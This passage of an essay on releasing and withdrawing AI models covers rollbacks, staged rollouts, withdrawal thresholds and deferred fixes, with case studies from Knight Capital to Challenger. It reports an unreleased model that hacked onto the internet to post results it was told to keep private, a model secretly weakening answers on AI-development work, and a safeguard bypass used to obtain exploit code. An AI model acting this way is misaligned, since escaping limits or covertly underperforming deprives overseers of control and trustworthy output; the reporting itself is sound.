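That is a high bar for a release that changes only a few words of the prompt, but a reasonable one for a release that changes the data format without a Prepare step, where failure is almost certain. If the shop automates most of the drill and cuts its cost to £30, the figure falls to 5%, and the shop can afford to run the drill before every release. A developer with millions of users should do that even without the saving, because it has much more to lose.

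### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback changes which version answers the next request. It can't recall weights that a developer has published.

Actions are also hard to reverse. By the time Knight's router stopped, the company had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning that it had sold shares it didn't own. Restoring the right software couldn't cancel those trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

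An AI agent with access to payments, email or other companies' systems can cause the same kind of trouble on a smaller scale. The shop can prepare by recording which version took each action, so that staff can list every refund the faulty version paid. During the drill, staff should check that this list is complete. The shop can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. If it holds each refund for 24 hours before paying it, staff who roll back on Friday can still cancel the bad refunds from the previous day, about 29 at the earlier rate.

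Staff also have to find and remove any incorrect notes that the faulty version saved about customers. If it wrote that a customer "is entitled to refunds without a return", the restored older version may read the note and keep paying those refunds.

A rollback also does not help people who have already acted on bad advice. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, it could correct only the answers the model gave afterward. If the harm could be serious, a developer should be able to identify the affected users and write to them.

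Users may also object to losing a version they like. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Some had grown attached to its manner and felt the change as a personal loss, which an average benchmark score wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI could respond quickly because it could still run the old model. This is a practical reason to keep the incumbent available for some weeks after a launch, even when the candidate has passed every test. But users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw a faulty version. If people have spent a month confiding in a model that turns out to encourage their delusions, removing it overnight may distress the users who are most at risk. A developer of a companion app should therefore decide before launch what it will tell users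 if it has to withdraw the model, and where it will direct those who need help. The furniture shop can skip this step because few people become attached to a refund assistant.

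## Releasing in stages and setting the conditions for withdrawal

A staged release limits how many people a fault reaches before a rollback ends it. The furniture shop could let its own staff use the new assistant first, then run it on copies of real enquiries, then give it to 2% of customers, and finally to everyone.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Broken tools, odd replies, actions beyond the model's authority | Questions that staff never ask |
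| Copied traffic | Crashes, slow replies, wrong answers to real questions | How customers react to the answers |
| A small share of users | Complaints, repeat enquiries, common harms | Rare or slow harms, overload |
| Everyone | Rare faults, determined attackers, overload | Harms that nobody measures |

Shadow testing sends a copy of each customer's message to the candidate, but the customer sees only the incumbent's answer. This tests the candidate on real questions without letting it mislead anyone. The shop must first disconnect the candidate's tools, or the candidate will pay refunds that the incumbent has already paid. The method also works poorly for long conversations, because the customer's later messages respond to the incumbent's answers rather than the candidate's.

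For the 2% trial, the shop should pick customers at random and keep each of them on one version. It should compare them with customers who used the current model on the same days, because complaints may rise after a bank holiday whichever model they use. Volunteers are easier to recruit but probably more forgiving than other customers.

### Internal use is already a release

A model can harm outsiders before any customer has it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Staff may also have versions without the public model's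 safeguards, which can make the internal version more dangerous.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get it. The company trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, staff can connect it to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. For an agent, the move to internal use may add more risk than the later release to customers, who can't give it access to OpenAI's own systems.

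In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays at several stages. The company had paused four different things, though news reports tended to treat them as one.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Using each newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones | 14 days |
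| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated |
| General release of some frontier models | Until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse |

The 14-day wait doesn't stop training or sales. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes it as an experiment and reports that safety work with a new model can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen it.

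Reuters also reported a pause in the general release of "new frontier models", which sounds like all of them. Business Today wrote "some", which fits better with what Anthropic was selling. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, so they were either released before the pause or not covered by it.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Anthropic's October share prospectus partly answers the first objection, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The newsletter concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The second objection is harder to answer, but an outside check is at least feasible. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest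 AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn.

The two-week wait has no withdrawal condition. Safety work during that time might well uncover a fault, but the press accounts describe no finding that would extend the wait for a particular model.

### How many people a small release protects

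The number of people a fault harms is roughly

daily users × share with the new version × daily rate of harm × days

Suppose a service has 100 million daily users, and a fault harms one in 10,000 of those exposed to it each day. If the developer gives the new version to 1% of users and withdraws it after a day, the fault harms about 100 people:

100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1 = 100

If everyone gets it and the developer takes four days to withdraw it, the fault harms about 40,000:

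100,000,000 × 1 × 0.0001 × 4 = 40,000

Most of that difference comes from the smaller share, but only if the developer notices the fault before widening access. Suppose the fault takes three days to show up in the data, and the developer goes from 1% to 10% to 100% on successive days. By the end of the third day, the fault has harmed 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,100 people. If the developer had stayed at 1% for all three days, it would have harmed 300. Widening access too quickly gives people much less protection, so the length of each stage should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. If a chatbot slowly encourages someone's delusions, the harm might take weeks to appear.

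### What a small release can't detect

Even without the fault, some users will come to harm. Suppose the incumbent harms one user in 10,000 and the candidate two. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test. The number of users it needs in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998) / 0.0001² ≈ 186,000

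The large service can do this easily, because 1% of its users is a million people a day. A service with a million daily users would have only 10,000 a day in its 1% group and would need about 19 days. The furniture shop has 6,000 conversations a week, so a 2% trial covers 120 a week. If each conversation counts as one user, the shop would need about 30 years.

These figures also assume that the developer learns of every harm. If users report only one in ten harms, the developer needs about 1.86 million users in each group, which even the large service would take nearly two days to reach. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.1 per 10,000, takes about 13 million users in each group even if every harm is reported.

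If a small company's trial turns up no faults, that is good evidence that the model has no common faults, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones. The shop will never have enough trial customers to measure how often addresses leak, so it has to deal with that risk through offline tests and limits on access.

### Writing a withdrawal condition

"Monitor closely and roll back if necessary" isn't a condition, because the people on duty on a Saturday night can disagree about what is necessary. A usable one names a measure, a threshold, a time window and an action, and makes clear whether software or a person takes the action. The shop might write these for its 2% trial:

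| Measure | Threshold | Window | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders refunded more than £50 without approval | One | Whole trial | Software stops all automatic refunds, then the person on duty rolls back |
| Replies that fail or never arrive | Three in a row | One day | Software returns trial customers to the incumbent |
| Conversations that end in a complaint | Seven | One week | The person on duty pauses the trial and reads them |
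| Monitoring data | None received | One hour | Software blocks any widening until someone investigates |

Software should act without waiting for a person when a fault does harm quickly and a false alarm does little harm. For example, stopping refunds for an hour by mistake annoys a few customers. A person should review a rise in complaints, since the cause may be unrelated to the model, such as a late delivery. The condition in the last row is easy to forget, but a dashboard that shows no problems may have stopped working.

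The shop can set the threshold for complaints from the current assistant's record. If 2% of that assistant's conversations end in a complaint, the shop should expect 2.4 complaints in a week's trial of 120 conversations, and seven or more would occur by chance about one week in 100. But if the new assistant doubled the complaint rate, the trial would reach seven complaints only about one week in five. A trial with 20% of customers would cover 1,200 conversations, and a threshold of 36 complaints would then catch a doubling about 97% of the time with a similar false-alarm rate. The larger trial would also raise the cost of the refund fault from £120 a week to £1,200. It makes sense to start with 2% of customers, check that the refunds are right, and then move to 20% to measure complaints.

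Checking the results too often creates false alarms. If the shop applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as the data comes in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The shop should fix the number of checks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, which is a little stricter than necessary.

The choice of measure matters more than these refinements. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in its user trial, so no threshold on users' ratings would have triggered its withdrawal.

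### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

Two of the largest recent outages began with changes that skipped the release stages their companies used for other software. Neither involved an AI model, but changes to a model's prompts, filters and settings can skip staged release in the same way.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It released new versions in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it also sent out frequent small data files describing new kinds of attack, which went to every customer at once. One sent at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 crashed the computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains that the file used 21 input fields while the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have. The tests had missed the mismatch because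 earlier files accepted any value in the last field.

CrowdStrike did not first try the file on a small group of machines. The fault crashed computers almost immediately, so even an hour's trial would probably have exposed it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these files in stages too.

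According to Google's incident report on its outage of 12 June 2025, the company had added a new check to Service Control, the system that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services. It released the code region by region, starting on 29 May. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On 12 June someone added such a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, the new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region.

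Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. The new check also had no switch for turning it on in one region first. A staged release can't test a feature that nobody uses during it. If the shop trials its assistant in a week when no customer returns damaged goods, it won't learn how the assistant handles those returns.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions then recovered, but in the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all requested data from the same database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. An AI developer could cause the same kind of overload by sending every user back to the old model at once, so the rollback drill needs to run under heavy traffic.

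### Stopping a release automatically

Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to stop bad updates to its Azure cloud (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, NSDI 2020). Many updates are in progress at any time, so the system first works out which one is causing trouble. It collects signs of failure, such as crashes and error messages, and checks whether they cluster on the machines that received a particular update, soon after it arrived. It then ranks the suspect updates, estimates how serious the damage is, and either lets the update continue or stops it.

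Li, Cheng and colleagues measured precision, the share of stops that were justified, and recall, the share of bad updates that the system stopped.

| Type of update | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the machines that run customers' programs | 92.4% | 100% |
| Software that manages those machines | 94.9% | 99.8% |

About one stop in 13 was a false alarm for the first type and one in 20 for the second, which seems acceptable given that the system caught nearly every bad update. The recall figures include only the bad updates that Microsoft eventually learned about. A system like this might have shortened Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, when engineers didn't know which change to undo, but only if it had the right signals. Gandalf relies on machine-generated failure reports, and a wrong answer from a model doesn't trigger one.

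Newer systems have the same gap. Meta's FBDetect, described in 2024, can detect increases in computing use as small as 0.005%, but it doesn't check whether answers are true. OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop an internal research model from producing output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT Home. Staff needed two and a half hours in September 2026. But a person or program still has to decide to give the command. No AI developer seems to have published precision and recall for a system that stops a release because the model's answers have become worse.

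The shop could build a modest version by having a second model grade a sample of trial conversations each night, but it would first need to know how often the grader is wrong. If the grader fails 3% of good answers and 1% of answers are actually bad, most of the answers it fails will be good.

### When a government orders the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

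On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't cause the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if such bypasses were grounds for recall.

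Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger. Anthropic wanted its product back, which may have biased the comparison, though it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. A pause of a day or two to check the report would have been easy to defend, but the suspension lasted until 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this the start of "a fragile truce".

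Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

The two sides had not agreed on a condition for withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. These measures are sensible, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. For the most severe cases, the company promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately. The proposal doesn't yet set a score at which a model should be withdrawn.

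Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension, but customers' software didn't necessarily switch to them. By 9:59pm on 12 June, requests from customers' software were returning errors that pointed to Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. The newsletter gets the weekday of the order wrong, so the exact minute may also be unreliable. A shop whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have had less than five hours' notice on a Friday evening. A tested fallback model would have helped that evening only if the shop's software switched to it automatically after repeated errors.

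Since its return, Fable 5 has automatically passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. At launch, it gave weaker answers without notice when it detected an attempt to develop a frontier language model. Developers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever this happened. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that some users alleged in November that Claude was again interfering with AI development work without telling them, though it was unclear whether the behaviour was related to the documented safeguards. Hidden safeguards also distort staged trials, because a company that tested Fable 5 on such work in its first two days would have been grading deliberately weakened answers and might have rejected a model better than the one it had.

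## Launching with a known fault and fixing it afterwards

Developers usually know about some of a release's faults, and it can be sensible to launch anyway and fix a minor one later. For example, the furniture shop's new assistant gets 8% of delivery dates wrong in weeks with a public holiday. About 100 customers a week ask about such dates, so about eight are out when their sofa arrives and need a second delivery, at £25 each. The fault therefore costs about £200 a week, while delaying the release for two weeks to fix it would cost £3,000.

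### How a deferral goes wrong

The harm starts on launch day, but the repair can slip past its planned date. If the shop repairs the assistant in two weeks, the fault costs £400. If the repair takes 15 weeks, the fault costs as much as the delay would have, and this can happen without anyone making a bad decision. Before launch, the product manager had a strong reason to get the fault repaired because it was blocking her release. After launch, the repair competes with every new feature, and the engineer assigned to it gets moved to the Christmas sale.

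The fault has been live for months when one of the eight customers turns out to be a journalist, and the repair becomes urgent. On Friday evening an engineer adds a line about public holidays to the prompt and releases it to every customer at once. The assistant with the new line is a new release candidate, and it has passed none of the blocking tests.

A team that argues for deferring a fix should estimate the total harm by multiplying the harm per week by the number of weeks until the fix works, which may be much longer than the time until the team plans to start work on it.

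### Prompt changes, filters and retraining

The three common repairs differ in how fast they arrive, whom they reach and what else they change.

| Repair | Usual time | Who gets it | Common side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Minutes to hours | Users of products with that prompt | Different answers on unrelated subjects |
| Filter outside the model | Hours to days | Users whose messages pass through it | Blocks harmless messages, misses reworded harmful ones |
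| Retraining | Weeks | Users of the new version only | Any behaviour may change |

A prompt change is a useful temporary fix. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours while it prepared the full rollback. But if a supplier changes only the prompt of its own chatbot, a furniture shop that uses the same model with its own prompt will still have the fault. When a supplier announces a repair, the shop should ask whether the repair is in the model or only in the supplier's product.

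Retraining reaches every product that moves to the new version, but it can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained models further on ordinary, harmless examples and found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A team that retrains its assistant to get delivery dates right could weaken its refusals in the same way. OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna, which aimed to reduce flattery, came with more factual errors.

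### How often a repair is wrong

The best figures on faulty fixes come from ordinary software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes to released versions were wrong and affected users. For faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39%. In 27% of the wrong fixes, the developer had never worked on the files involved, which is a good reason to give a deferred fix to someone who knows the system.

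These figures include repairs that failed to remove the original fault and repairs that created a new one. Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, counts only the second kind. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes his estimate that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new fault, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

A fix for one regression can accidentally introduce another, and the fix for that one can do the same. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe such sequences in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*.

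The risk adds up quickly when a team launches with a long list of things to fix later. If each repair has probability *q* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten repairs is wrong is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

That is 52% with Jones's 7%, and 94% with the highest overall figure from Yin and colleagues.

No one seems to have measured a comparable rate for repairs to language models. A line in a prompt is much simpler than operating-system code, but its effects are harder to predict, and a bad line won't crash anything. Until someone measures the rate, a team could reasonably assume that one repair in five will need a second attempt and plan time for it.

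### The claim that late fixes cost far more

Many engineers believe that the later a fault is found, the more it costs to fix, and a popular figure is 100 times as much. If this were reliably true, it would be a strong argument against deferring any fix. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim to its sources and tested it on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014.

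The sources for the claim that faults cost more to fix later were weak. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or related work. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. A NASA report listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the nine were made-up examples. The data behind the older studies were no longer available to check. Some later evidence supported the claim, including a report from the telecoms company Nortel that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing.

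In the 171 projects, developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each fault entered the software and when they removed it. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each checking or testing task by the number of faults it removed. These are some of the median times per fault.

| Where the fault began | Removed early | Removed late |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing |
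| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing |

Removing errors took significantly longer at only one late stage in the study than at the earlier ones. Developers took a median of 24 minutes to remove planning errors while testing individual components, compared with 8 minutes during requirements review.

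This is good evidence against a hundredfold rise during development, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference, because the times varied so much that a doubling could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes in early review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. All the projects also used the same disciplined method, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed and promoted it. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people.

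More importantly for a release decision, the data cover only the period before delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that because the old studies found steep rises even before delivery, the lack of any here counts against the whole theory. That's a fair reply to those studies, but the data still don't include the cost of repairs once customers have the product.

For the shop, the answer may not matter much, because an engineer can write the line about public holidays in an hour, before or after launch. The reason to repair a fault early is that customers suffer from it in the meantime, even if the repair would take no longer later. Repairs that involve more than the model, such as correcting a month of wrong notes about customers, can take longer if they are delayed.

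### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone the company hadn't intended. Two days later it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. The limit worked without anyone having to understand why the model behaved as it did, but it also interrupted harmless conversations, and Microsoft began to relax it within a week.

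It is less clear whether Microsoft knew about the fault before launch. In November 2022 a user of an earlier version, called Sydney, complained on Microsoft's support forum that it was rude. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft that it could take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft said it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for long social conversations.

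Microsoft had signs of trouble and launched anyway, but there is no public record of it deciding to defer this particular fix. The people who approved the launch may not have read the forum complaint, and the warning was about strange answers in general rather than a measured fault with a repair scheduled.

### Grok, July 2025

xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before the chatbot praised Hitler. Over the 4 July weekend it updated the published instructions to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Then, at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July, came the faulty update that xAI blames. According to the company's statement in Engadget, it brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. These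 made Grok draw on users' existing posts on X even when the posts were extremist, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3pm the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so it took at least three hours to stop them. It froze Grok's account on X but left the private chatbot running. It also removed the old code and reorganised the system around it. As at Knight Capital, an update had activated old instructions that should already have been removed.

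By its own account, xAI discovered this fault after launch, so it doesn't count as a deferred fix. But an earlier fix had evidently left a way for bad prompt changes to reach users. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, removed it, and promised stricter review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, another bad change reached users and stayed in place for most of a day.

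### The Challenger waivers

The clearest record of a blocker becoming a formality comes from spaceflight. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup for the first.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known about the weakness for years. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. In 1982 NASA officially accepted that the second seal couldn't be relied on as a backup. Its rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

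In 1985 engineers found that a booster's first seal had failed on one flight and that gas had also eaten into the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, equivalent to a release blocker. Mulloy, who was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

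#### How the constraint lost its force

Marshall's 1980 written definition treated a serious open problem as a constraint until someone resolved it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the flight. Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage and checking whether it was still within past experience. That test is much easier to pass, because each damaged seal that survives becomes part of past experience, so a problem could recur on every flight and still pass.

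One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette and summarised the reasoning as "we got away with it last time". If a fault has a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there is still a 74% chance that six flights in a row will go well (0.95⁶). Six successes are therefore weak evidence that a seventh flight is safe.

The Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers, and that no system required them to consider either.

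#### What happened to the repair

Headquarters asked for a review of the joints in April 1984. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the final answer came 15 months later. By October 1985 the team working on the seals had only eight to ten engineers. One member, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

One attempted fix may have made the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two seals to check for leaks. At the low pressure they first used, putty in the joint could hold the air in and hide a leak, so they raised the pressure. But the stronger blast also made holes in the putty, which shielded the seals from hot gas. In the joints at the rocket nozzles, the share of flights with seal problems rose from 12% to 56% when the pressure doubled, and to 88% when it doubled again. NASA had also changed the putty around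 the time of the first increase, so the pressure may not explain all of the rise. Both organisations knew that the check could cause the damage, but they kept the higher pressure because it made the check more reliable.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair was still in development. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it". NASA's system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint didn't come up as open in the final review.

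#### How much the waivers explain

The constraint formally concerned the nozzle joints, but a different kind of joint failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put a constraint on that kind too, since the damage had discredited the calculations for both. The weather also mattered, because the joints were at about 31°F and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against it, and their managers overruled them.

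So the waivers weren't the only cause, and obeying the constraint on the nozzle joints might not have led anyone to repair the joint that failed. But grounding the shuttle in July 1985 would have prevented the January flight and given the repair team good reason to ask for everyone's attention.

### Is deferral a common cause of failure?

Accounts of failed launches often mix faults that someone knew about with faults that nobody had found, but a developer can defer fixing only the faults it knew about.

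| Case | What the organisation knew before launch |
|---|---|
| Challenger | A recurring fault, with a repair in progress |
| GPT-6.2 | More omissions in reports, measured and left in place |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' doubts, vague or specific depending on the account |
| Bing | Signs of odd behaviour |
| Grok, July 2025 | Nothing about this fault, on xAI's account |
| Anthropic's serving faults, 2025 | Nothing |
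| CrowdStrike and Google Cloud | Nothing |

Only the first two cases are clear deferrals, and the omissions in GPT-6.2's reports haven't caused a publicly known disaster. GPT-4o and Bing were launched despite a warning, which is a related mistake, but nobody in either case had logged a fault and scheduled its repair.

These cases came from published accounts of well-known failures and releases, so counting them can't show how often deferral causes failure. Companies defer thousands of small repairs, and most of these delays presumably do no great harm and never become public. Companies also rarely publish what they knew before a failed launch, so outsiders probably assume that some known faults were discovered only afterwards. The evidence supports calling deferral a recurring cause of failure, including in one of the worst engineering disasters on record, but not a common one.

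A company could settle the question for itself by keeping a record of its waivers. After two years, it could count how many deferred faults it fixed on time, how many caused more harm than expected, and how many serious incidents came from faults it had waived.

### When a deferral is acceptable

The shop can defer a fix if it can put an upper limit on the harm. Eight failed deliveries a week is a rough limit, because only so many customers ask about public holidays. Judging a fault "probably rare" isn't enough, particularly if someone could trigger it on purpose. The shop shouldn't defer a fix when the fault could cause irreversible harm, such as an injury or a leaked address, however few cases it expects.

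There should also be a safeguard that already works. For the delivery dates, ordinary software could print the courier's own date under every reply about a delivery. Staff should test this on the release candidate before anyone signs the waiver, because otherwise the waiver depends on an unfinished safeguard as well as an unfinished fix.

The shop also needs to check that it can deliver a repair in time. It can send a harmless prompt change, such as a new greeting, through the blocking tests and out to customers, and time how long that takes. If it takes nine days, the shop shouldn't promise to repair the fault within a week. One named person should own the repair and have time set aside for it, because if "the AI team" owns it, each member can assume that another is working on it.

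#### An expiry date that means something

The waiver should expire well before the fault has cost as much as delaying the launch would have. For the delivery-date fault, that point comes at 15 weeks. The repair should take two weeks, and a second attempt would take two more. A six-week waiver comfortably allows for both attempts and some testing, and it limits the cost of the fault to £1,200.

What happens when the waiver expires matters more than the date itself, and it has to be something the shop would actually do. If the rule is to withdraw the whole assistant, the shop would lose £1,500 a week to prevent £200 of harm. Someone will sensibly extend the waiver instead, and everyone knows this in advance. If the rule is that software starts passing questions about public holidays to staff, this costs £250 a week, a net loss of £50. The shop can accept that loss, but the product manager will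 still want to avoid it.

The switch should withdraw the faulty feature automatically unless someone stops it. If withdrawal needs a meeting, a busy team can leave the feature running by not holding one.

A waiver should also lapse when the conditions it was based on change. Challenger flew in colder weather than any of the flights used to justify its waiver. If the shop signs a waiver for an assistant that only answers questions, and later lets the assistant rebook deliveries, the old estimate of harm no longer applies.

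#### Who signs

The person who signs should have no stake in the launch date. Mulloy may have acted in good faith, but he was judging his own boosters each time. In a small firm where the owner does everything, an outside accountant or a friendly competitor's engineer would be better than nobody.

Any renewal of a waiver should go to someone more senior than the last approver, with new evidence about the fault. A lack of incidents should count as evidence only if the model has been used enough for problems to have shown up. The new approver should also see all open waivers together, since several small faults may affect the same customers.

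### Two sample waivers

The shop's product manager asks for two waivers before a launch. The first is for failing a blocking test that requires the assistant to get 98% of delivery dates right in every kind of week. The second is for giving a stranger a customer's address in 12 of 3,000 test conversations.

| | Delivery dates | Customers' addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fault | 8% wrong in holiday weeks | 0.4% of attempts succeed |
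| Expected harm | £200 a week | About one leak a year |
| Safeguard | Courier's date under every reply, correct in 200 test conversations | Filter for postcodes, which caught 11 of the 12 leaks |
| Repair | Prompt change, ready to test in two weeks | Prompt change, ready to test in two weeks |
| Owner | A named engineer, two days a week | A named engineer, two days a week |
| Expiry | Six weeks | Two weeks |
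| On expiry | Software passes holiday questions to staff | Software removes access to addresses |
| Signatory | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Decision | Grant | Refuse |

The first is easy to grant. Even if the safeguard fails completely, the shop loses £1,200 over six weeks but saves £3,000 by not waiting. Customers who miss a delivery get another one free, and the shop should probably apologise to them too.

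The second request has a shorter expiry date than the first and a filter that caught most of the leaks. At one leak a year, the chance of a leak in those two weeks is about 4%, but that estimate assumes that strangers try about five times a week. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 28% chance of getting an address, even if the filter really does catch 11 leaks in 12. The true catch rate may be lower, because the filter looks only for postcodes. A leak would also be hard to put right, since a free delivery can't make up for a leaked address.

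The finance manager should also consider the row about expiry. If the shop can remove the assistant's access to addresses in two weeks' time, it can do so before launch and still release the new assistant on the planned date.
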